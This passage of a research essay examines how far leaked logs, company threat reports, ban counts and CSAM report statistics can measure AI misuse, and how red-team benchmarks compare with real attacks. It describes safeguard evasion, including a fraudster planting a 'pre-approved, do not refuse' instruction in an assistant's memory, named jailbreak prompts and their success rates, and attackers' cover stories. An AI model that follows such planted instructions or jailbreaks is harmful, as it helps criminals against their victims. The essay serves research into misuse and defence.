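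The most elaborate case appears in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. The report describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. The Russians appear to have controlled a research organisation, the Social Research Center, through a fictitious woman called Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre had real employees in the region, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been their own research.

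AI played a smaller part in the Russian campaign than the headlines suggest. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them make campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They did use it to create fake leaked documents. OpenAI rated the campaign's impact as Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. The rating covers the whole campaign, including the work of people who may never have used ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how much the AI contributed.

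The operators' reports to their superiors are revealing but unreliable because, like ransomware gang members boasting in a chat, the operators wanted to look successful. OpenAI therefore investigated the impact for itself. It found that false stories placed in established media appeared to reach more people than posts from fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that the Iranian operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles that real outlets published. These articles are better evidence than an operator's report because anyone can look them up. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats whether foreign influence campaigns in general change readers' minds as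 an open question.

#### Google and Microsoft

Google's reports combine evidence from accounts using its model Gemini with findings from its wider security work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) concluded that state-backed hackers and propagandists had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities" that would fundamentally change the threat. The report covers the last quarter of 2025, when these groups were using Gemini to research targets, write phishing messages and fix code. One Chinese group returned several days a week for help with its code, but Gemini refused to build anything that would have broken the rules. Another Chinese group, APT31, posed as a security researcher trying out a new tool.

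Google could sometimes trace what users did after a chat. A group it calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and credentials, and shortly afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts. Few session logs or leaked prompts connect a request to its use so clearly. But Google had not found in public any of the propaganda articles or images that operators made with Gemini.

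The February finding also depended on which company was looking. Google wrote that it had seen criminals advertise autonomous agents but had no evidence yet of their use in real attacks. Anthropic had published the GTG-1002 case three months earlier. The two statements are compatible because Google was reporting what it had observed itself. But a reader who saw only Google's report would have underestimated what attackers could already do.

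By May 2026, Google's assessment had changed. Its Threat Intelligence Group described a move towards "industrial-scale" use of AI and reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to its developers. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many targets at once, but their own errors probably disrupted the plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google doesn't believe they used Gemini, according to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, in which case its abuse monitoring could not have caught them. Strictly speaking, the case doesn't contradict the February finding, which concerned spies and propagandists rather than criminals.

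In July 2026, Microsoft's threat researchers described a campaign they named CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic writes that the Russian espionage group it describes used this method to redirect hotel guests' internet traffic and send malware to their devices. Microsoft published first and has different data, so its report supports Anthropic's account of the hacking method, but Anthropic remains the source for what Claude did.

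### Why bans don't measure misuse

A count of banned accounts seems to provide the total that the case studies lack. Anthropic (2025) began publishing this count with data for the second half of 2024, and the latest figure, from Anthropic (2026), is nearly eight times the previous one.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
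| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

These numbers count what Anthropic did, which depends on its rules and its detection as well as on its users. If $V$ people break a rule, each opens $a$ accounts on average, the company catches a share $d$ of those accounts, and it bans $F$ accounts by mistake, the number of bans is

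$$B = V a d + F.$$

If twice as many people broke the rules, each opened twice as many accounts, and the company caught twice the share of those accounts, bans would rise eightfold even though the number of offenders had only doubled. Operators sometimes come back under new accounts, as the Russian propagandists in OpenAI's 2025 report did, so $a$, the number of accounts per offender, can be well above one.

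The grounds for bans may also have widened. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described bans as a response to violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. Since January 2026, the description has also covered its terms of service and its list of supported countries. The 11.4 million could therefore include someone who wrote harmless emails from an unsupported country. Bans under the Usage Policy also cover a mix of conduct. When Anthropic looked for abuse before the 2024 US elections, most of what it removed was ordinary campaign material, which its policy forbids, rather than disinformation.

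The number of active accounts is missing, but Anthropic has estimated misuse as a share of revenue in the filing for its stock-market listing. Customers who broke its rules brought in between 5% and 7% of its revenue from January to September 2026, by its estimate, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). A company is liable for misleading investors, so it has reason to be careful with such a figure. But the figure doesn't measure the share of users who break the rules or how much harm they do, since a reseller or a competitor copying the model can spend heavily, while a stalker may be using a free account. Anthropic also warns in the filing that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, which gives it a conflict of interest.

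### The surge in reports of AI-related abuse images

CSAM reports show that a count can be very misleading when nobody knows what it includes. US companies send these reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) through its CyberTipline. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The jump first became apparent in July 2025, when the New York Times reported 485,000 for the first half of the year under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet.

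Of those 485,000 reports, 380,000 came from Amazon, and none concerned an AI-generated image. Amazon had been scanning the data it uses to train AI models, much as Anthropic scans uploads, and reporting files that seemed to match known images of real children. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces the confusion to a box on the reporting form labelled "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for newly generated images, for text prompts, for uploads and, in Amazon's case, for old photographs found in training data. At least

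$$\frac{380{,}000}{485{,}000} \approx 78\%$$

of the half-year's reports therefore had nothing to do with people using AI to make such images.

Many of Amazon's reports may not have involved abuse images at all. An Amazon spokesperson said the company deliberately set its scanner to catch too much, which produces "a high percentage of false positives", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). The reports did not include the files or their fingerprints, so NCMEC could not check. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports that Amazon says it warned NCMEC when it set up the channel in 2024 that it would lack the information to make the reports actionable. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn it had learned of the false positives only in January 2026.

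NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) confirms Amazon's share with full-year figures. It attributes 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports (73%) to Amazon and breaks down the rest.

| Reports in 2025, without Amazon's 1.1 million | Number |
|---|---|
| Users altering CSAM files with AI tools, without prompts | Over 145,000 |
| Link to AI, but too little information to tell how | Over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from uploaded images and text | Over 30,000 |
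| CSAM found in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

These categories add up to about 330,000, roughly 70,000 fewer than the 400,000 that should remain, though rounding may explain part of the gap. The number of reports that involved AI-made or AI-altered images could be as low as 7,000 or as high as 285,000, depending on how the altered files and the reports that nobody could classify are counted.

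Before this breakdown appeared, Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM. That conclusion now looks too strong. Even with Amazon's reports removed from the later total, AI-related reports rose about sixfold, from 67,000 to 400,000. The earlier total may also include 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division filed in 2024. If it includes all of them, reports from everyone else rose about elevenfold. Part of that increase must reflect companies looking harder. According to MediaPost, OpenAI alone filed about 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier, a rise that worse behavior by its users is unlikely to explain on its own.

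The same caution applies to Anthropic's reports to NCMEC. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and submitted 15,079 reports a year later, but these figures count different units, and Anthropic had since added classifiers that look for previously unknown images. Of the 15,079 reports, 12,614 were matches with known images. In those cases, people uploaded abuse images to an AI service, which is a serious crime but a different one from using AI to make them.

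### Can outsiders check?

The main objection to threat reports is that the companies choose the cases and keep the logs. Anthropic acknowledges that it selects cases, describing those from September 2026 as the most notable and novel it found rather than typical misuse. A company benefits from publishing cases that make it look vigilant, and has less reason to describe an attack it noticed only after the damage was done.

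| Publication | Cases | Accounts banned | Denominator | Evidence of outcomes | Technical indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Selected operations in seven areas | Activity disrupted in every case | None | Stolen records, types of victim | Malware names, signs of infection |
| Guru and colleagues | 832 accounts, anonymised | All 832 | None | Impact, as part of a risk score | Attack techniques |
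| OpenAI, October 2026 | Two influence campaigns | Two clusters | None | Published articles, reach in the media | Names of the front organisation and its persona |
| Google, February 2026 | Named state-backed groups, new malware | Assets disabled, no total | None | Phishing that followed the use of Gemini | Malware names and methods |
| Anthropic's ban figures | None | 11.4 million in six months | None | None | None |
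| Anthropic's stock-market filing | None | None | Revenue | None | None |

Companies have good reasons for holding back the logs. Tamkin and colleagues cite users' privacy and competition, since usage data reveals a company's customers to rivals. Providers, like security firms, also have to protect the victims whose data appears in attack logs, and publishing the signals that led to a ban would help other attackers avoid bans. These are strong reasons to withhold raw conversations but much weaker reasons to withhold totals. A company could publish how many accounts it investigated, how many it banned for each type of violation and how many active accounts it had, without exposing any user.

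Outsiders have mostly checked the companies' accounts against traces that operators left elsewhere, such as the Iranian articles or the hotel attacks that Microsoft described. NPR, CNA and Antoniuk all based their stories on OpenAI's report, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Outsiders can also test a provider's account against logs leaked from the operator's side, but in the Mexican case Anthropic commented only through journalists, and OpenAI published nothing to compare with the logs.

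The Amazon episode is the best example of an outside review that changed what people believed. NCMEC had received every report but could not tell what they contained, and it was journalists at Bloomberg who found out. NCMEC has since told Pfefferkorn that it is modernising its reporting system over several years to allow more detail, but that companies will still decide how much to disclose.

An auditor with access to the 11.4 million accounts Anthropic banned could read a random sample of 1,000 and estimate the share banned for any common reason to within about three percentage points. The auditor could publish the totals and keep the conversations confidential. The auditor would also need a sample of accounts Anthropic had not banned to find out what its monitoring had missed.

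## How far the samples can be trusted and generalised

Until someone carries out such an audit, readers have to judge leaked, seized and published logs by what outsiders can check. The large leaks are probably genuine, and they are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen. But they are a poor guide to how common each kind is, because some operators are much more likely than others to have their logs exposed, and nobody has measured the difference.

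### Checking that a leak is genuine

Analysts usually test a leak by comparing it with facts that a forger could not easily have known. The Intercept (2023) describes how a journalist did this with the records of 255,000 patients, which a hacker had taken from telehealth companies working with an anti-vaccine group. The journalist searched for patients' email addresses in an older leak from the social network Gab, found several, and read those people's public posts. One patient had posted that the drugs had arrived, about a month after the consultation listed in the telehealth records. In another case, the journalist logged in to a source's Twitter account with her permission and downloaded from Twitter a second copy of 11,000 leaked messages.

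Researchers can rarely get a second copy of an AI conversation, because normally only the provider has one, but they look for evidence elsewhere to check gang chats. Computer Weekly's *On the murky trail of one of the leaders of Black Basta* describes several checks on Black Basta's messages. Victims named in the chats matched known victims. Bitcoin that the leader, GG, paid to colleagues came from the same source as funds at an address already linked to Tramp, a criminal who had used that name since the Conti gang broke up. An anonymous source had also supplied older private chats between Tramp and another member on a different messaging service. On 21 June 2024, the Armenian authorities reportedly arrested the man whom the leakers had identified as GG, and GG posted nothing from that day to 2 July.

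No single check is conclusive. Bitcoin transactions are public, so a forger could write messages to match them. A forger who had read about the arrest could also delete 12 days of GG's messages. Together, the checks make it very unlikely that somebody invented the whole archive, but they don't show that every message in it is genuine.

Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* (2017) shows how an altered document can pass among real ones. In October 2016, hackers stole the emails of David Satter, a journalist critical of the Russian government. A pro-Russian group then published several of his documents without visible changes, along with one altered document. The original listed 14 articles from a Radio Liberty project. The altered version listed 24 and made Satter appear to be paying Russian journalists and activists to criticise their government. Almost all the added articles were real publications,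 so checking that they existed would have made the forgery more convincing. The group posted the document as screenshots, which carry none of the original file's metadata. Citizen Lab found the changes by comparing the document with Satter's own copy.

Outsiders don't have a ransomware gang's original chats to check a leak against, so a single striking message about AI deserves less trust than a pattern across many messages from several members. The Black Basta leaker wanted to hurt the gang, and an analyst quoted by Communications of the ACM warns that people in such disputes may use a leak to damage a group's reputation. An invented remark about ChatGPT would have done the gang little harm, so any planted material is more likely to be in messages about unpaid shares or attacks on Russian companies.

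Forgery is also getting easier. Antoniuk reports that Russian influence operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and audio scripts, some of which circulated online. A forger could use a model in the same way to write months of plausible gang chat.

Removing material is easier still. *Lab Notes* (2026), a practitioner's study of Claude Code's session files, found that nothing protects them from tampering, so anyone who controls the machine can edit or delete them. Analysts can compare a transcript with the operating system's record of which programs ran, if the owner had switched that record on. They can also compare the timestamps inside transcripts with those of the files. OALABS Research worked out from file timestamps that the intruder's copy of Claude had been in use for months before it reached the hijacked server. Anyone can change a file's timestamp, but the intruder had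 no obvious reason to.

Even a genuine log can contain false statements. NPR reports that the influence operators in the OpenAI case told their superiors they had provoked a response from a member of the European Parliament, but such a boast needs separate evidence.

### Choosing what to count

Once analysts trust a log, they have to decide whether to count messages, sessions, operators or victims. The choice can reverse a ranking, as it does for the ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share in WildChat. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) counted how often people used seven well-known jailbreak prompts copied from the internet. These are four of them.

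| Jailbreak prompt | Times used | Users | Uses per user | Replies flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |

Narotica was the most popular prompt by number of uses but came third by number of users, and Do Anything Now had two and a half times as many users. A company deciding which prompt to block first might want the ranking by uses, while a researcher asking how many people try to jailbreak a chatbot needs the ranking by users.

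Agents widen the gap between units further. A simple request in the *Lab Notes* experiment led to 97 commands. Different units in a criminal's files can also look alike. In the agent-fleet case, CloudSEK found 66 administrator credentials that belonged to site owners, besides the 12,000 WordPress backdoors. Each backdoor was also an administrator account, but the attacker had created it. A report of 12,000 stolen credentials would therefore overstate the number by a factor of about 180.

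Operators are hard to count because people use several names. The Black Basta chats contain about 50 pseudonyms in roughly 100 rooms, and Computer Weekly cautions that these may not belong to 50 different people. The leader appears as GG, Tramp and AA.

Coding each session separately can also hide how an operator got the AI to help. A Russian-speaking fraudster in the Cisco Talos collection wrote into the AI's persistent memory that all targets were "pre-approved" and that the AI should not refuse on ethical grounds, and the program applied this to every later session. A coder who read only one of those later sessions would conclude that the model had helped without being deceived, so coders need the memory and configuration files as well as the conversations.

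#### Do the coders agree?

Two people can read the same log and disagree about what happened. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) used a language model to judge whether users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot had completed their tasks, and two people then checked a sample. The two people agreed on only 62% of the sample, when guessing would have produced agreement on about 49%. That gives a kappa of 0.25, kappa being the measure of agreement beyond chance that Gray and colleagues used for the Conti chats. The model agreed with one person on 52% of the sample and with the other on 39%.

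The sample had a higher share of rare labels than ordinary conversations do. After adjusting for this, Hicke and Tomlinson estimated that the model would agree with the two people on 72% and 81% of all conversations. They found that the disagreement arose partly because the model often marked a conversation as incomplete when the user had no definite task, such as when the user wrote only "Hi". They therefore treat the label as a rough sign of how concrete a task was. Judging completion is harder for coders of attack logs, who have to decide whether a break-in succeeded.

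Percentages of agreement can look impressive when the behaviour is rare. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers on WildChat. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of users' messages, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05%. Both flagged 3.73%, and neither flagged about 89.5%, so they agreed on 93.3% of messages. But two classifiers that flagged messages at random at those rates would agree on 86.8%, which gives

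$$\kappa = \frac{0.933 - 0.868}{1 - 0.868} \approx 0.49.$$

At least one of the two tools flagged 10.5% of WildChat's messages as toxic, and both flagged 3.7%. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth. Both tools may have missed other toxic messages.

#### Letting an AI read first

Few teams can read a large leak in full. OALABS used ASF Triage, the tool Claude had built for it, to put the sessions in order. SpyCloud gave a language model much more discretion, having it filter the Black Basta chats by subject. After several runs with different subjects and instructions, the team had reduced more than 180,000 messages to daily summaries. Filtering for political intrigue left only a handful of messages.

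SpyCloud published no error rate, so readers can't tell whether the model kept so little because there was little to find or because it missed relevant messages. Dividing the chats into 24-hour blocks can also split a conversation, so a remark such as "it wrote the letter" may look irrelevant if the mention of ChatGPT is in the previous block.

AI operator logs are full of text meant to get a model to treat an attack as legitimate, and this text may also mislead the model doing the triage. That model's safeguards may also stop it from processing the worst sessions, much as Claude's blocked some of OALABS's own requests. Researchers should separately report any sessions the model refused to process, since omitting them or marking them harmless would undercount serious misuse.

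### Correcting for who gets exposed

Even perfect coding can only describe the operators in the sample. Let $p_i$ be the true share of operators who belong to type $i$, and let $e_i$ be the chance that such an operator's logs reach researchers. Extended to any number of types, the formula used for shared and uncensored chats gives the type's share of the sample as

$$s_i = \frac{p_i e_i}{\sum_j p_j e_j}.$$

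Suppose that 20% of operators are careless and have a 10% chance of exposure, while everyone else has a 1% chance. Careless operators then make up

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.10}{0.20 \times 0.10 + 0.80 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.020}{0.028} \approx 71\%$$

of the sample. A researcher would see mostly careless criminals, although four out of five are careful. Collecting more logs by the same route wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 71% more precisely.

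If the researcher knows the chances of exposure, the correction is simple. Divide each observed share by its chance of exposure, then rescale the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{s_i / e_i}{\sum_j s_j / e_j}.$$

In the example, 71.4 divided by 10 is 7.14, and 28.6 divided by 1 is 28.6. The careless share is 7.14 out of 35.7, or 20%, as it should be. Only the ratio between the chances affects the answer, so the researcher needs to know only that one is ten times the other, not that they are 10% and 1%.

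Usually nobody knows the ratio either, but a researcher can still calculate what each plausible value would imply. With two types, if one is $r$ times as likely to be exposed as the other, its true share is

$$p = \frac{s}{s + r(1-s)}.$$

| How many times likelier careless operators are to be exposed | Their true share, if they make up 71% of the sample |
|---|---|
| 1 (equally likely) | 71% |
| 2 | 56% |
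| 10 | 20% |
| 50 | 5% |

Someone who is confident only that the ratio lies between 2 and 50 should report a range of 5% to 56%, which is wide but excludes the 71% that a simple count would give.

Published logs can easily overrepresent some types of operator by a large factor because exposure takes four steps. The operator has to use software that keeps logs and leave them where somebody else can get them, and somebody then has to find the logs and decide to publish them. If one type of operator is twice as likely as another to pass each step, it is 16 times as likely to appear in the published record.

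Weighting cannot correct for operators who have no chance of being exposed. Someone who turns off transcripts and runs an open model on a well-secured computer may have almost no chance. Researchers can still set limits on how common a type of operator is. Suppose a quarter of all operators could never be exposed, and a corrected sample shows that 40% of the rest are novices. The overall share of novices is then between 30%, if none of the hidden operators are novices, and 55%, if all of them are.

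Providers could help to measure attackers' chances of exposure instead of guessing them. A provider could sort all the attackers it had banned in a year by skill and check how many from each group later turned up on exposed servers. OpenAI had already disabled an account it linked to the Hermes operator whose files Unit 42 found, so such matches do occur. The result would apply only to attackers the provider had caught.

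### Searching for rare misuse

A random sample of conversations would avoid most of this selection problem, but rare behaviour is hard to measure even then. Take a million messages, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector that catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag 950 of the 1,000 harmful messages and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is

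$$\frac{950}{950 + 9{,}990} \approx 9\%.$$

Someone who treated every flag as misuse would overstate it elevenfold, even though the detector's accuracy sounds high. If $f$ is the share of messages flagged, researchers can correct the estimate with

$$p = \frac{f - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false positive rate}},$$

where sensitivity is the share of harmful messages that the detector catches. But the correction is fragile. If the detector's true rate of false positives were 0.9% instead of 1%, the same number of flags would imply about 2.1 harmful messages in every 1,000, twice as many as before. Researchers would therefore have to measure the false positive rate very precisely, on the same kind of messages. A rate measured on schoolwork would be little use for erotic role-play.

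Finding nothing is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a share $p$ of messages is harmful, the chance of seeing none in a random sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest value of $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with an empty search:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a search of a million random messages finds no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as about three per million, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, three per million would be 3,000 harmful messages daily.

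The rule assumes that the search catches every harmful message. If the search catches only half, the limit doubles to six per million. The rule also assumes that the messages are independent, which they are not if they come from the same people. The Chat & Ask AI sample, for example, contained a million messages but only 60,000 users. If the search had found no user planning an attack, up to one user in 20,000 could still have been doing so.

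The same arithmetic applies to AI triage. If SpyCloud's analysts read 1,000 randomly chosen messages that the model had discarded and found nothing about AI, as many as 0.3% of the discarded messages, or about 540 out of 180,000, could still be about AI. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of six overlooked messages, they would have to read about 39% of what the model discarded. Random checks can show that a triage model misses many relevant messages, but they can't be relied on to find a single important exchange that it missed.

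### Refusals and uplift

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, so researchers need to know how many harmful requests there were. Refusals per session, the figure available for the OALABS intruder, doesn't account for that number. It can also combine models that behave very differently, such as the mainstream and uncensored models that one Talos operator used in turn. If the mainstream model had refused all ten of its requests and the uncensored one had carried out all 990 of its own, only 1% of the requests in the log would have been refused.

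Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal and which requests are harmful. In one Talos case, the model agreed to confirm a suspected flaw by reading data but would not change or delete anything. An automatic count of blocked requests would probably miss this partial refusal. The makers of the Hephaestus toolkit described fragments of an attack in neutral verbs, which makes those requests hard to classify too. A researcher who goes by the wording would treat a fragment as harmless and leave it out of the refusal rate's denominator, while one who goes by the purpose would count it as a harmful request that the model failed to refuse.

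Zhao and colleagues come closer to a usable rate, because WildChat contains both the known jailbreak prompts and the replies. They counted a jailbreak as successful if either classifier flagged the reply as toxic. Success ranged from 16% for Do Anything Now to 71% for JailMommy. Unflagged replies were not necessarily refusals, since some might have been harmless answers.

Logs are even less informative about uplift, because they don't show what the same person would have done without AI. At most, they show AI filling a gap in someone's skills. For example, the Brazilian tester in the Talos collection asked for a spreadsheet containing a hidden attack, and the model built a file that Talos thinks the tester could not readily have made alone.

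Selective publication can make AI seem to help attackers when it doesn't. If 500 attackers used AI and 500 didn't, and AI made no difference to their 10% chance of success, about 50 in each group would succeed. If security firms wrote up only the successful attackers who used AI, because those made the best stories, the published cases would show AI users succeeding every time instead of 10% of the time.

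Comparing one operator's results before and after adopting AI would be better. Researchers could do this with dated logs and a gang's list of victims, but the operator would also have gained experience and might have switched to easier targets. To separate these effects from AI's, researchers would need data on several similar operators who adopted AI at different times, which no published collection offers.

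### Incentives, duplicates and delay

The firms that publish most of this material choose both the cases and the questions. Talos opens its August 2026 analysis by saying that criminals' use of AI is "exploding". That may well be true, but readers can't check it without totals. Talos also advises companies to prepare AI agents for their security teams, and its parent company sells security products. SpyCloud, which sells protection against stolen passwords, focused particularly on them when it read the Black Basta chats. Its findings can be accurate and still mislead readers about how much of the gang's work involved stolen passwords.

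Reports on the same attacker, such as OALABS's analysis and Help Net Security's article about it, should count as one case. Researchers can find duplicates by matching server addresses, cryptocurrency wallets, malware files and victims. Firms often withhold these details, so some duplicates will remain.

Duplicates are also useful, because the overlap between two collections can show how many operators both missed. If one firm finds $n_1$ operators, another finds $n_2$ and they have $m$ in common, the total is roughly

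$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Biologists use this method to count fish by tagging some and seeing how many tagged ones turn up in the next catch. It works only if every operator is equally likely to be caught. Return to the example in which 20% of operators are careless, and suppose there are 10,000 operators in all. Each of two firms searching independently would find about 280 of them, with about 21 in common, most of them careless. The formula would give

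$$\frac{280 \times 280}{20.8} \approx 3{,}800,$$

little more than a third of the true number. (The expected overlap is 20.8.) When careless operators keep turning up in everybody's collection, researchers may wrongly conclude that they have already found most of the operators.

Leaked logs reach researchers late, which distorts the picture of trends. The Black Basta file went online on 11 February 2025, and researchers noticed it nine days later. By then its newest messages were almost five months old and its oldest 17 months old. Any conclusion about how the gang used chatbots therefore concerns the models of 2023 and 2024.

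Counts by date also undercount recent cases, because many have not yet become public. Suppose 20 cases occur every six months but only a quarter become public within the same six months. A chart drawn at the end of the latest period would show a fall from 20 cases to 5, even though the number of cases had not changed. A sudden rise can be just as misleading if more security firms have started searching for exposed AI logs.

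### WildChat as a comparison

Researchers need a record of ordinary use to compare with leaked logs, and WildChat is one of the few large public ones. Zhao and colleagues built it by putting a GPT-3.5 chatbot and a GPT-4 chatbot on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Users didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data collection agreement and then confirm that they accepted it. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team collected more than a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. They used automatic tools to remove names, phone numbers and similar details before publication.

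WildChat has several advantages over a leak. Its creators describe how they collected it, it includes the replies, and other researchers can repeat an analysis. It can also show change over time, such as the sharp fall in the share of toxic replies after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update of OpenAI's models that month. Someone with a single leaked database would rarely have enough months of data, or know enough about how the service had changed, to make that argument.

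WildChat isn't a neutral sample of AI users. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of its users' messages, compared with 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large set of real conversations, and 0.16% in ShareGPT. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that free access without an account may have attracted people on low incomes or from countries where ChatGPT is banned, as well as people who wanted explicit or forbidden content. Since the users are anonymous, nobody can tell how many belong to each group.

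Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with about 12,000 Copilot users, drawn at random from groups with different activity levels. WildChat's mix of tasks most resembled that of Copilot's heaviest users. At the start of the study period, simple factual questions made up 62% of tasks on Copilot and 32% in WildChat. The later WildChat data also contains huge numbers of near-identical prompts that probably came from programs. Microsoft can't release the Copilot conversations, so outsiders can check only the WildChat half of the comparison.

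Counting people in WildChat is also hard, because the only identifiers are scrambled IP addresses and technical details of the browser. One person may have several addresses, and an office or university may share one. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people write stories with ChatGPT, linked conversations that seemed to come from the same user at different addresses. Hicke and Tomlinson instead removed addresses with very many conversations, or with more than three countries, states or languages. This removed only about 0.2% of addresses but about 21% of conversations. The filter makes sense in a study of typical users, but it could remove the people who matter to a study of misuse, since someone who resells access or sends abusive prompts all day would look much like a shared network.

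The collection also changes. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* notes that the maintainers have removed some users at their request. Studies that use different versions can therefore get different results.

WildChat's usefulness as a comparison depends on the type of misuse. Of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, 88.5% were sexual, and all other categories together made up only about 0.7% of all messages. WildChat is therefore a reasonable comparison for leaks from companion apps, if researchers apply the same classifier to both. It is a poor comparison for the break-ins of 2026, because its users were talking to chatbots, not directing agents that could run commands on other people's machines.

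### A checklist for readers

1. Find out how the logs got out and who chose which parts to publish.
2. Look for evidence from outside the leak, such as payments or a second copy, and check whether it supports the particular message quoted or only the archive as a whole.
3. Check what the study counted, and whether counting people or victims would change the result.
4. Look for agreement between coders beyond chance. If an AI did the first reading, check whether anyone sampled what it discarded.
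5. Find the denominator of every percentage. If there is none, treat the study as a set of cases.
6. Ask which operators were likeliest to be exposed, which could never have appeared, and how far the result would move if they were included.
7. Separate what the AI was asked to do from what it produced, and both from what happened to a victim.
8. Treat a claim of uplift as an opinion unless the study compares similar operators with and without AI.
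9. Note when the events happened, which models were involved, and whether the same attacker appears in another report.

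## How the logs compare with red-team assumptions

Red-teamers have to guess how people will misuse a model, and recovered logs let outsiders check some of those guesses. Most operators in the logs behaved differently from what common tests assume, though the evidence is stronger for some differences than for others. Many testers rely on benchmarks, fixed lists of requests that they put to one model after another. The requests are usually openly harmful and unrelated to each other, and a typical test scores whether the model gives away dangerous information. Testers who disguise their requests often use elaborate tricks. Much of the testing is motivated by concern about catastrophes such as engineered pathogens.

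| Assumption in common tests | What the logs mostly show | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful wording | A plausible cover story | Several sources for hacking, but requests for sexual content are often explicit |
| One request at a time | Long projects with repeated troubleshooting | Several sources |
| Elaborate evasion | A plain claim to have permission | Several sources for the claims, mainly one for the absence of elaborate tricks |
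| Information is what the user wants | Agents that act, or finished images and text | Several sources |
| Catastrophic harm | Ordinary crime and sexual content | Several sources, none of which could rule out rare catastrophes |

### How datasets pass on their assumptions

Some of these assumptions persist because researchers reuse one another's data. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who work with red-teaming datasets, ten of whom had reused existing ones. One chose a dataset that earlier papers had used so that the results could be compared fairly. But people who reuse a dataset also adopt its makers' decisions about what counts as harm. One interviewee drew questions from BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of harm, and two others drew on AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. Others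 filtered their data with an automatic classifier and so adopted its definition of harm.

The interviewees rarely challenged these definitions. But one removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, another popular benchmark, because the labels didn't match their own understanding of copyright. Another kept mostly requests for illegal advice because they considered fake news about celebrities less severe.

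Nineteen of the 22 interviewees tested single requests, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. A fraud investigator, for example, might have told them how long a romance scam takes. However, 15 of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also excluded projects on security exploits and code generation when they recruited, so their findings provide little evidence about how companies test hacking agents.

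### Openly harmful wording

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) counted the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and found many that make bad intentions explicit, such as "without getting caught" and "commit identity theft". Golchin and Wetter argue that these phrases trigger a model's safeguards artificially, so a model can pass the test by recognising its vocabulary.

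They also measured how much the requests repeat one another. Software scored the similarity of every pair, and a request counted as unique if its similarity to every other request was below a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-identical partner. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a sample of 520 school mathematics problems. HarmBench had much less repetition, with 16% duplicates at 0.85.

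Repetition makes AdvBench smaller than it looks. About 57 of its requests are unique at the 0.85 threshold, and each of the other 463 has at least one close match. Counting each group of matches once leaves at most

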